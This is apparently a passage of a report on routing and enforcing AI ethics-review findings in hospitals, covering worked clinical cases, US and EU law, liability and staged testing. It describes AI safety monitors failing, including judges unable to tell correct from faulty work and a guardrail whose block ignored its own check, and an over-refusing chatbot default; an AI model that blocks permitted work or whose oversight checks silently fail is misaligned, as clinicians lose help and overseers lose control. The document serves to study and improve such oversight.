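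> *p*(1 − *q*)*H* > *D*

Severe and irreversible harms raise *H*. Urgency raises *D*, and so does a long wait for the second person.

For a planned transfusion in a patient who has refused blood, invented values of *p* = 0.95, *q* = 0.8 and *H* = 100 make the left side 19. If the harm from waiting an hour is 2, the system should hold the transfusion. For the drowsy student with meningitis, the reviewer may be much less sure that the refusal is valid. With *p* = 0.4, *q* = 0.5 and *H* = 50, the left side is 10. If the harm from delaying antibiotics is 80, the system should not hold them. Even in an emergency, the formula does not justify overriding a valid refusal, because the patient's right to refuse does not depend on how much harm the refusal causes.

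A hospital can estimate *p* from the reviewer's record in shadow mode. Agreement between different kinds of reviewer is also evidence. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a rule checker found 71% of planted clinical faults, a majority of AI judges found 87%, and the two together found 97%. A hospital could therefore warn the clinician when either objects. Agreement between repeated reviews by the same model is weaker evidence. In Mitsuyama and colleagues' study, Llama-3-8B gave the same answer three times to all 60 dilemmas, but endorsed the proposed action in only 17% of its answers, compared with 39% to 44% for the other four models.

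When the reviewer is unsure, the system needs a default response. The clinicians who helped design a mental-health chatbot in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) chose to block. On a test for excessive refusals, a revision of the rules and the accompanying prompt raised the share of blocked conversations from 6% to 16%, mostly because of this default. The clinicians kept the default after seeing the increase. Their choice may suit a chatbot whose user could be alone and in crisis. In a hospital, a note is usually a better default because an oncologist can check a doubtful finding against the record.

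Doubtful findings should not force a revision either. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used AI feedback to improve invented medical cases. When they treated every comment as a required fix, the model over-corrected and removed clinical detail, so they made the comments advisory.

### The routing table

The system goes down this table and uses the first row that applies. It logs the finding in every case.

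| Order | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading the draft would itself cause serious harm, and someone can verify the fault from the record | Withhold the draft, tell the clinician why, and write a new answer from correct data |
| 2 | Waiting would endanger the patient | Show the draft at once with the finding, and review the case afterwards |
| 3 | The fault is minor | Show the draft unchanged |
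| 4 | The reviewer is unsure | Show the draft with a note and the evidence, or with a pop-up if the possible harm is serious |
| 5 | A new draft can fix the fault without settling a disputed question | Revise at most twice, checking each version |
| 6 | Revision has failed or the question is disputed, and the right person can answer in time | Escalate, and hold any step that nobody can undo |
| 7 | The same, but nobody can answer in time | Show the clinician the draft, the finding and the case for each option. Favour the step that keeps the most options open, and have someone review it the next day |

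Disclosure comes before urgency because another patient's data will not help in an emergency. Urgency comes before confidence because resolving doubts takes time. Holding a step is also dangerous, as the delays in the warfarin trial showed, so row 6 limits the hold to irreversible steps.

A pattern across many drafts goes straight to the AI oversight committee, because no single draft contains the fault. The table is a proposal based on the evidence above, and no study has tested it. A hospital would have to define "minor", "unsure" and "in time" for itself.

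### Three cases

| Condition | Ignored wish | Another patient's data | Weaker pain relief for one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | High | High | High |
| Reversibility | Reversible for a few weeks | Irreversible once someone reads the data | Doctors can change the next dose but cannot undo past pain |
| Urgency | Days | Depends on the patient's condition | Some patients are in pain now |
| Reviewer's confidence | High that the draft omits the wish | High | Low from one draft, higher after a large comparison |
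| Can a new draft repair it? | Yes | Only by starting again from the correct record | No |
| Person available | Oncologist | Treating clinician, then the privacy office | Oversight committee, within a week |
| First response | Revise | Withhold | Escalate, and warn clinicians |

#### The ignored wish

The draft recommending palliative care reaches row 5 because showing it would not in itself cause harm, the decision can wait a few days, and a revision can add the patient's request without deciding whether to grant it. If the patient confirms the request and the oncologist still disagrees, the case moves to row 6 and goes to a senior colleague.

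The recheck has to do more than look for a mention of the request. A pilot study in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) gave four models one cancer case and one heart case, each with different statements of what the patient wanted. The models acknowledged the patient's wishes every time, but their treatment recommendations moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of aggressiveness, which the models scored themselves.

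A patient's wish should not always change the medical advice, so a small change in the recommendation is not necessarily a fault. The concern is that a draft can appear to have considered a wish that had no effect on it. Basu also used a second AI pass to audit the ethics of one model's recommendations for the heart case, and the audit changed none of the study's measures. The reviewer of the cancer draft should therefore check whether the draft gives a reason for departing from the request, and whether that reason addresses what the patient wants.

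#### Another patient's data

The draft with another patient's HIV result stops at row 1, so the system withholds it and starts again from the correct record. The privacy office receives the log entry. If the clinician has already read the draft, it is too late to withhold it, and the privacy office has to handle a disclosure.

The Duke rule would catch this only if the software had looked up the wrong patient number. If a laboratory had filed the result in the wrong record, the numbers would match and the draft would pass. A second check could compare the name and date of birth on each document with the patient's.

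#### Weaker pain relief for one group

Suppose the software appears, from its log, to recommend weaker pain relief for women than for men after the same operation. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested lower pain medication needs for women. In the more recent *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models on invented patients who differed only in race and sex. None of 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after correction for the number of tests. But their results on opioids were less precise, and an earlier part of the study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points, so the hospital has to test its own system.

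The test should compare drugs and doses, because a system could offer pain relief to everyone and still give one group less. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) found that asking only whether a model would deny treatment no longer distinguished between the models it tested.

The test also has to allow for randomness. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Instability Floors*, 2026) ran identical cases through an AI agent ten times and compared every pair of runs. The agent's action differed in 8.7% of comparisons, and in 17.9% when the question was whether to urge caution with controlled drugs. So some differences between a man's draft and a woman's would appear even if sex had no effect.

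Counting those differences is a poor way to find bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no action in a given case,

> expected share of differing pairs = average share that differ on identical reruns + *δ*²

where *δ* is the gap between the two groups' chances of receiving the action. Suppose the system recommends a strong opioid in 60% of runs for men and 50% for women, with the same chances in every case. Identical reruns would differ 48% of the time for men and 50% for women, an average of 49%. Pairs of one man and one woman would differ 50% of the time. A gap of 10 percentage points has added only 1 point.

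The direction of the differences is much more informative. In 1,000 such pairs, the man alone would get the opioid about 300 times and the woman alone about 200 times, an imbalance that is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 pairs, the counts would be about 30 and 20, which could easily be due to chance. A few striking examples from the log are enough to start an investigation but cannot establish the bias.

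While the committee investigates, clinicians should see a reminder to assess each patient's pain before following the suggested dose. Withholding the drafts for women would remove advice from a group that may already get too little help. Raising their doses automatically could be dangerous, because the gap does not show which group gets the right treatment. In the tests by Young and Matthews, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The committee should compare both groups' doses with the hospital's pain guideline before deciding what to correct.

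### When one condition changes

Suppose the cancer patient develops a serious infection, and the doctor has two hours to decide whether to move her to intensive care. The draft recommends comfort care. After one revision it also states that she wants all available treatment. She confirms this, but the doctor believes intensive care would only prolong her dying.

During the day, an ethics consultant can reply within the hour, so row 6 applies. The consultant talks to the patient and the doctor before anyone makes an irreversible decision. At night the hospital has no ethics consultant on call, so row 7 applies instead.

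The screen now shows the doctor both options and the reasons for each. The default is to start the treatment the patient wants and set a time the next morning to review it, because staff can stop intensive care later but can't reverse a death. But intensive care can be distressing, and the patient's family may find stopping treatment harder than not starting it. The doctor can override the default but has to record why.

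The software can also give the doctor some of the help the ethicist would have provided. *How to introduce medical ethics at the bedside* evaluates METAP, a decision-making model with four levels of support. At the first level, staff consult a short guide with core ethical knowledge and checklists before asking anyone else. A hospital could link such a guide to night-time findings.

If the patient had minutes instead of hours, row 2 would apply and the doctor would immediately see the first draft with the finding. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* describes this conflict in cardiac care, where staff may have to act within minutes but an ethical discussion with the patient and family takes longer.

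Other changes alter the response too:

| Case | Changed condition | New response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored wish | A later note suggests that the patient has changed her mind | The reviewer is unsure, so the oncologist sees the draft with both notes |
| Ignored wish | Two revisions fail to explain why the draft departs from the request | The finding goes to a senior colleague, and the clinic holds the referral |
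| Another patient's data | The patient is bleeding heavily | The system still withholds the draft, but tells the clinician at once to proceed without it |
| Weaker pain relief | One woman is in severe pain now | Her clinician assesses and treats her without waiting for the committee |

### Whether software should decide contested questions

In the night-time case, the routing table leaves the decision to the doctor on duty. Some ethicists think software might eventually make such decisions itself. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a prototype that advises whether to go ahead with a treatment. Staff enter 20 facts about a case, and the program returns a number from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour). Meier and colleagues do not intend it for unsupervised use in the foreseeable future, but they see much to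 gain from such programs in emergencies when people cannot make all the moral decisions that arise.

METHAD learned from 69 cases, and on cases held back for testing it agreed with textbook solutions and the team's ethicists 75% of the time. For futile treatment, the category closest to the cancer case, agreement was only 60%, though that figure comes from nine cases. Current language models are far more capable, but it is still just as difficult to decide what counts as a correct answer.

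*Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) collects the arguments from 44 publications. Supporters argue that software could reach small hospitals without an ethics service and relieve relatives who have to decide for a patient. Critics worry that it would reduce a patient's values to statistical patterns, reproduce existing biases, and leave clinicians with less practice in ethical reasoning. Only one of the five tools discussed, METHAD, existed, and it was a proof of concept.

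Supporters can also argue that physicians' own decisions are arbitrary. Chandak and colleagues gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of them, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, so a patient's treatment could depend on who was on duty. The 12 language models they tested were much more consistent. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and most models' priorities fell within the range found among the physicians.

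That consistency also creates the main danger, because a model's preference for prolonging life could affect every patient in every hospital that uses it, while a physician's affects only that physician's patients. The models' answers were also no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians. A system therefore cannot rely on inconsistent answers to identify contested questions and send them to a person.

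Another objection would apply even to a model that always chose well. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that moral responsibility requires someone who understands moral norms, acts consciously and can answer for the decision, and that no AI system meets these conditions. A supporter might reply that a patient benefits from the right decision whoever makes it, but the cancer patient may also want someone to explain the decision and reconsider it if she objects. This argument counts against letting software decide, but not against using its advice.

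In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argue that an ethics program trained on committees' verdicts can at best match the committees. An AI that reads scans can surpass radiologists because later tests show which patients had cancer, but ethical verdicts have no such independent check. The program could still help when no committee can meet. For hard cases, they suggest that it show which decision follows from each weighting of the values. In row 7, the system could do this at night by showing the doctor that giving most weight to the patient's request favours intensive care, while giving most weight to avoiding suffering favours comfort care.

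The developers of any such system also make moral decisions in advance. METHAD at first gave too much weight to treating competent patients who had refused, so its developers added training cases in which the refusal was decisive. A hospital does something similar when it writes a rule to stop a transfusion after a valid refusal. The software applies the rule automatically, but people chose it beforehand and can change it. That is easier to defend than letting a model choose between values the hospital has never ranked.

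It is difficult to decide which questions are settled. When Chandak and colleagues asked physicians to label which values each option promoted or violated, pairs of physicians agreed only 59% of the time. A hospital could put past cases to a panel of its own clinicians, ethicists and patients, automate the response where nearly all of them agree, and send the rest to a person. The panel should also examine the default in row 7, because keeping options open usually means continuing treatment, which favours patients who want more of it over those who fear being kept alive too long.

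## Legal duties and liability

The law limits how hospitals and developers can enforce ethics findings. In the United States, software that doesn't show the reasons for its advice may lose an exemption from medical device rules. In the European Union, people who oversee high-risk AI must be able to override it. If a patient is harmed, a court may also ask who saw the finding and what they did about it.

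### Independent review under US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
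2. It works with medical information, such as notes, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it.

For software to meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends a plain-language account of its purpose, inputs, method and testing. Each answer should also show the relevant facts about the patient and list any missing information. In one of the agency's examples, a program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the list.

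The guidance does not discuss AI reviewers, and it is not binding. The effects in this table are therefore an interpretation:

| Response to a finding | Probable effect on the exemption |
|---|---|
| Revision that adds a missing fact | Little, if the answer gives its real reasons |
| Hidden revision that changes the recommendation | Weakens the claim to it, because the clinician cannot see what drove the change |
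| Disclosed withholding of a whole draft | Little, because there is no recommendation to review |
| Silent removal of one option from a list | Weakens the claim to it, because the list looks complete |
| Warning | Little, since FDA's exempt examples include notices about drug interactions |
| Hard stop | May fail the third criterion by directing the clinician's judgment |

If a finding led the model to change its recommendation from palliative care to chemotherapy, the answer should give the patient's request of 3 March as the reason so that the oncologist can review the actual basis for the advice. The oncologist does not need every discarded draft.

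The guidance also favours showing more than one option when more than one is reasonable. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If both palliative care and third-line chemotherapy are reasonable for the cancer patient, a draft that recommends only one falls outside this policy. An answer that presents both, with reasons for each, fits the exemption better.

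FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, however well its advice is explained, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not defined which decisions are time-critical. Advice on antibiotics for the student with meningitis would almost certainly count as time-critical.

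Software that loses the exemption can still be sold legally if its developer meets the requirements for devices, which may include getting FDA clearance before sale. Software that advises patients directly cannot use this exemption, although FDA chooses not to enforce the device requirements for some low-risk products.

### The US rule against discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) addresses "patient care decision support tools". The term covers software and even paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*.

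Under section 92.210, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, according to the American College of Radiology.

Section 92.210 remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The US health department (HHS) does not list section 92.210 among the affected provisions in its *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026). It is less certain how actively HHS will enforce the section. The American College of Radiology notes that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised.

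A language model that reads a patient's whole record usually takes in age and sex, and often race, so a hospital should assume that the duty applies to it. The hospital should also assume that the duty applies to an ethics reviewer that affects the advice clinicians receive. The paired cases described earlier would be good evidence of a reasonable effort.

The rule also affects how a hospital responds to a bias it has found. US law closely links language to national origin, so the earlier plan to stop showing treatment recommendations for patients who need an interpreter could itself be discriminatory. Having a person check the drafts for these patients, or suspending the feature for everyone, carries less legal risk.

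### Logging and human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including duties to keep logs and allow human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to two dates:

| Why the system is high-risk | Clinical examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III of the Act lists its use | Triage of emergency patients; deciding who is eligible for public healthcare | 2 December 2027 |
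| It is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one | Most software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment, including the adviser in the cancer case | 2 August 2028 |

According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, only a narrow group of devices that manufacturers can certify themselves, such as some in the lowest risk class, may fall outside the second row. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) acknowledges that manufacturers did not get the single set of rules they wanted under medical device law, although the Commission can limit duties under the Act where device law already gives equal protection. Emergency triage software may fit both rows, in which case its developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

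Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Adding a reviewer that can withhold answers might be such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

#### What the logs are for

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that these records serve to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to help the developer and the hospital monitor the system. If the log stored only final answers, it would be hard to notice that a reviewer had started blocking too much.

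The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires hospitals to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Patients often have years to sue, so a hospital that deletes all its logs after six months may lose the evidence it needs to defend itself. But data protection law requires a reason for keeping health data longer.

The Omnibus also allows hospitals using high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

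#### The power to disregard or stop the system

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
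- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These powers belong to the people the hospital assigns to oversight, who need not include every clinician. Withholding a draft from an oncologist can therefore be lawful, but someone at the hospital must be able to see what the system withheld.

Hard stops are more difficult to defend. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* argues that an override does not satisfy Article 14 if it requires escalation to a second team, because nobody will use it. On that reading, a hard stop that needs a colleague's approval is unlawful. But Article 14 allows oversight to vary with the risk, and a hospital could assign the override to a senior doctor who is always on call. The emergency route described earlier, in which a clinician can go ahead alone, would make a hard stop easier to defend under either reading.

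The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", and the designer of an ethics reviewer has to decide what that state is. If stopping the reviewer let unchecked drafts through, clinicians might not realise that the check was missing. If it blocked every draft, they would lose all the software's advice at once. Blocking drafts is safer where clinicians can work without the software, provided they can see on screen what has happened.

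### When a clinician overrides a correct finding

A malpractice plaintiff in the United States or Germany generally has to show that the clinician had a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured the patient. A clinician breaches the duty by failing to do what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances. An ethics finding can help prove that the clinician knew about the problem, but it doesn't create the duty.

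A patient who receives a transfusion they refused may not need to prove poor medical care to win damages. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), a Canadian doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman after a car accident, although she carried a card in her purse refusing it. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld an award of $20,000 for battery, even though the transfusion may have saved her life. A doctor who overrides a correct finding about a valid refusal risks similar liability, and the log is evidence that the doctor was warned.

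The cancer case is much harder to bring to court. If the oncologist dismisses the finding and refers the patient to hospice without asking what she wants, and she dies two months later, her family could argue that he should have discussed the decision with her. They would also have to show that his failure to do so caused an injury, which would be difficult because third-line therapy offers little extra survival. Malpractice law therefore gives hospitals only a weak incentive to prevent many ethical faults.

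No reported court decision appears to concern a clinician who overrode an ethics finding about an AI draft. The best available evidence on how a court might decide such a case comes from experiments in which people judged doctors who disagreed with AI on medical questions.

#### Experiments on treatment advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a physician chose between two doses of chemotherapy for a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where courts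 rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

| AI's advice and physician's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
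| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

In all three groups, rejecting standard advice was rated significantly less reasonable than accepting it. Accepting and rejecting non-standard advice received similar ratings.

A physician who rejected one dose gave the other, so the table also shows how people judged the same treatment with and without the AI's support. American adults rated either dose about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported it. A clinician who disagrees with AI may therefore look worse even when giving standard care.

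#### Experiments on missed diagnoses

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. They read about radiologists facing lawsuits over a missed abnormality. These are the results for a missed brain bleed:

| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
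|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and are more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that AI makes errors. Similarly, if a hospital knows that only 27% of its ethics reviewer's flags are correct, that figure could help a clinician explain why she doubted a flag, though less so if the finding quoted a clear refusal.

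A later study by members of the same team, with nearly 300 participants, tested whether a radiologist's workflow also affects how mock jurors judge liability. In every version of the case, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist missed the bleed. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, than if the radiologist had read it both before and after. Even when the radiologist had read it twice, 53% sided with the patient, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

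The equivalent of a second reading for an ethics finding would be to check the record or ask the patient again, and write down the result. An override with the recorded reason "Spoke with the patient this morning" should be easier to defend than one with "Clinical judgement".

None of these experiments involved an ethics finding. They also did not cover conflicting advice from two AI systems, which can arise when one reviews the other's draft. If an oncologist follows the draft and dismisses the finding, a jury might blame her for ignoring the reviewer or excuse her for following the draft.

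### When a false block delays care

If the system withholds a sound draft, the clinician still has a duty to treat the patient. A doctor who knows how to treat meningitis cannot usually defend a delay by saying that the software offered no answer. The position is different if a hard stop prevents the doctor from ordering the antibiotic. The hospital chose the stop and decided who could lift it, so a patient could argue that the hospital was negligent in leaving nobody available at night to lift it.

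A patient suing for malpractice over a delayed drug would have to show that the delay caused harm. In the warfarin trial, four patients waited too long for a drug but none came to harm, so they would have had little basis for a claim. A hospital that judged its hard stops only by lawsuits would miss such delays.

A developer may be liable too. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a US federal appeals court revived a claim against the maker of hospital ordering software. The plaintiff argued that the software's design had delayed oxygen monitoring after surgery for a patient who suffered brain damage. The EU's new product liability directive goes further. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

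Dividing responsibility is harder when several AI agents produce one answer. Xie and colleagues warn that an error can pass from one agent to the next until nobody can trace it to a single component. They also cite research in which people working with AI tended to take the blame for failures, while the system as a whole got credit for successes. Suppose one agent misreads a date, a second therefore treats an old refusal as current, and a third blocks the draft. Without a record of each step, the doctor who accepted the block may be the only person whose part in the delay is visible.

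### When a hospital logs a pattern and does nothing

A hospital is often liable for the mistakes of the clinicians it employs, but it can also be at fault itself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that hospitals owe patients certain duties directly, including a duty to adopt and enforce adequate rules for their care. The patient has to show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the problem. Not every American state follows the same rule.

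An ethics log can be evidence for or against a hospital when a patient is harmed. Suppose the log shows in January that the system's drafts omit patients' recorded wishes twice as often for those who need an interpreter. If the hospital has done nothing by August, a patient harmed by such an omission that month could use the log to show what the hospital knew. If the hospital had investigated within a week and warned clinicians, the log would support its defence.

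A hospital would still face this risk without the log. A court can find that a hospital should have known about a problem it never looked for, and section 92.210 requires reasonable efforts to look. In the EU, *Article 26* will require more. If a hospital has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it will have to inform the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. Waiting for an agreed repair date, as in the interpreter plan, might then be too slow.

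Accreditors also place responsibility on the hospital. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It advises hospitals to set up a formal structure for overseeing AI, monitor the tools they use, and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, but it may still matter in court. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Supreme Court of Illinois allowed a jury to consider accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of how the hospital should have acted. A hospital that promises to review every pattern within a week should therefore have the staff to do so.

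### Whether a court can demand the log

In American federal courts, each side can generally obtain information that is relevant to the case, proportionate to its needs and not privileged. State courts, which hear most malpractice cases, have broadly similar rules. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* (2016), a New York court ordered a hospital to produce the audit trail of a patient's electronic record, which shows who opened the record and when. An ethics log that shows when the oncologist opened a warning would be relevant for the same reason.

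Some reviews of safety and quality have legal protection. The federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects material that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses errors. Most states also protect the deliberations of committees that review the quality of care. These laws are meant to let staff discuss mistakes openly. They generally do not protect the original facts, so a hospital cannot hide a patient's record by giving a copy to a committee.

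| Record | Likely position in an American lawsuit |
|---|---|
| The draft, the finding and the clinician's reason for an override | Usually open to disclosure |
| The time at which the clinician opened the warning | Usually open to disclosure |
| Minutes of a quality committee discussing the pattern | Often protected, depending on the state |
| Analysis prepared for a patient safety organisation | Protected by federal law if the hospital followed the required process |

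The federal protection under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 has limits. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) the state's Supreme Court held that the Act did not override that right. A hospital should therefore set up its review process with a lawyer before it starts collecting findings. The safest approach is to keep the log of individual cases separate from the committee's analysis and to assume that a court may read the log.

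Once a hospital expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant entries even past their normal deletion date. If it deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the hospital.

In Europe, the new product liability directive lets courts order a developer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Under the AI Act, a national body that enforces equality law can request documentation about a system from the authority supervising it, and that authority can obtain it from the developer or the hospital. A regulator could therefore obtain a record of unequal pain relief without any patient going to court.

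## Testing enforcement before and after release

The log is the main source of evidence on whether enforcement works, and a court may also read it. Testing should start before any clinician sees a finding and continue for as long as the system runs.

### Step 1: Run the reviewer in shadow mode

Researchers also call shadow mode a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), which concerns AI for reading tissue samples, describes the usual form. Developers freeze the system, run it on live clinical data in the setting where they intend to use it, and hide its output from clinicians. This can reveal problems that tests on old records miss, such as notes that arrive too late for the reviewer to read. Li and colleagues suggest the same step before AI graders influence care.

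Collecting the reviewer's verdicts is easy, but someone also has to judge whether they were right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the output against the clinical facts at the site.

To test an ethics reviewer, a clinician and an ethicist should each judge a random sample of drafts against the record before they learn the reviewer's verdict, because they may copy a verdict they have already seen. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a trial that found a similar effect in an AI model, which repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first.

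The sample needs drafts the reviewer passed as well as ones it flagged. In four weeks, the hypothetical system produces 28,000 drafts and flags about 1,900. If the readers judge 300 flagged drafts and find that 81 flags (27%) are correct, the true share is probably between 22% and 32%, which is precise enough to rule out automatic blocking. If they also judge 1,000 passed drafts and find 2 faulty, the true fault rate among passed drafts could be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%, so the reviewer might be catching anywhere from 73% to 99% of all faulty drafts.

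Shadow mode also raises an ethical problem. If clinicians already use the drafts, the reviewer may flag one that recommends a transfusion the patient has refused, but the clinician won't see the flag. Withholding that warning to protect the test would be hard to defend. The hospital can hide the drafts too until testing ends, or have someone read the most serious flags immediately and call the clinician.

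### Step 2: Plant cases with known faults

Planted cases give a better estimate of what the reviewer misses, because the hospital knows which drafts are faulty. Each faulty draft needs a matching draft with no faults, since otherwise a reviewer that flags everything would get a perfect score.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* used this method. It added single faults to correct records of AI agents' work, which produced 416 faulty copies, and had six AI judges assess the copies and the originals separately. Its main measure was

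> discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of matched originals flagged

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct originals, and their discrimination between correct and faulty cases was about zero. On a test with only faulty cases, they would have appeared to catch more than half of the faults. When they saw every step and the data behind it, discrimination rose to 0.75. An ethics reviewer likewise needs to see both the draft and the patient's notes.

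A matched set for the cancer case could look like this:

| Version | Content | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound draft | States the request of 3 March, explains the recommendation and suggests a conversation | Pass |
| Faulty copy | Leaves out the request | Flag |
| Harmless edit | Says the same as the sound draft in a different order | Pass |
| Changed record | Leaves out the request, but a later note says the patient has withdrawn it | Pass |

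The test set should include rare and dangerous cases, such as the student with meningitis and the draft with another patient's HIV result. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) notes that some studies of medical AI removed emergencies and unusual cases before testing, so they could not detect a model that handles them badly.

Each planted case should also go through the whole system, because a check can reach the correct verdict without the system acting on it. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) reproduced this fault in NeMo Guardrails, software for adding safety checks to AI systems. The check flagged the output, but the software still let it through because the decision to block did not use the check's result. The tester therefore has to look at the clinician's screen, the log and the phone of whoever should receive an escalation.

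Checking the screen is not enough to test confidentiality, because an AI agent can read private data without repeating it in its answer. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) tested controls on the lookups and counted both those wrongly allowed and those wrongly refused. Its statistics treat five wordings of one patient's case as a single group. A hospital should also group five versions of the cancer case, because they are not independent tests.

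Tests with planted faults cannot show what share of flags will be correct in live use, because faults are much rarer in real drafts. For the strongest judge in the fault-injection study, 25% of flags would be correct if 1% of cases were faulty, and 63% if 5% were.

### Step 3: Release in stages

Enforcement should start with responses that a clinician can easily ignore or undo. The conditions in this table are suggestions:

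| Stage | What clinicians see | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing from the reviewer | Readers have judged the sample, and planted faults trigger the right response |
| Notes, in one clinic | The draft with the finding beside it | Clinicians open the notes and find most of them useful |
| Revision | The new version, with access to the first draft where that is safe | Revised answers keep the clinical content |
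| Pop-ups and required reasons | An interruption for serious findings | Reasons are specific, and no urgent care has to wait |
| Withholding and hard stops | A block, for faults that someone can verify from the record | None, but someone must be able to lift a block at any hour |

Drafts that contain another patient's data are an exception, and the system should withhold them from the first day that clinicians use it.

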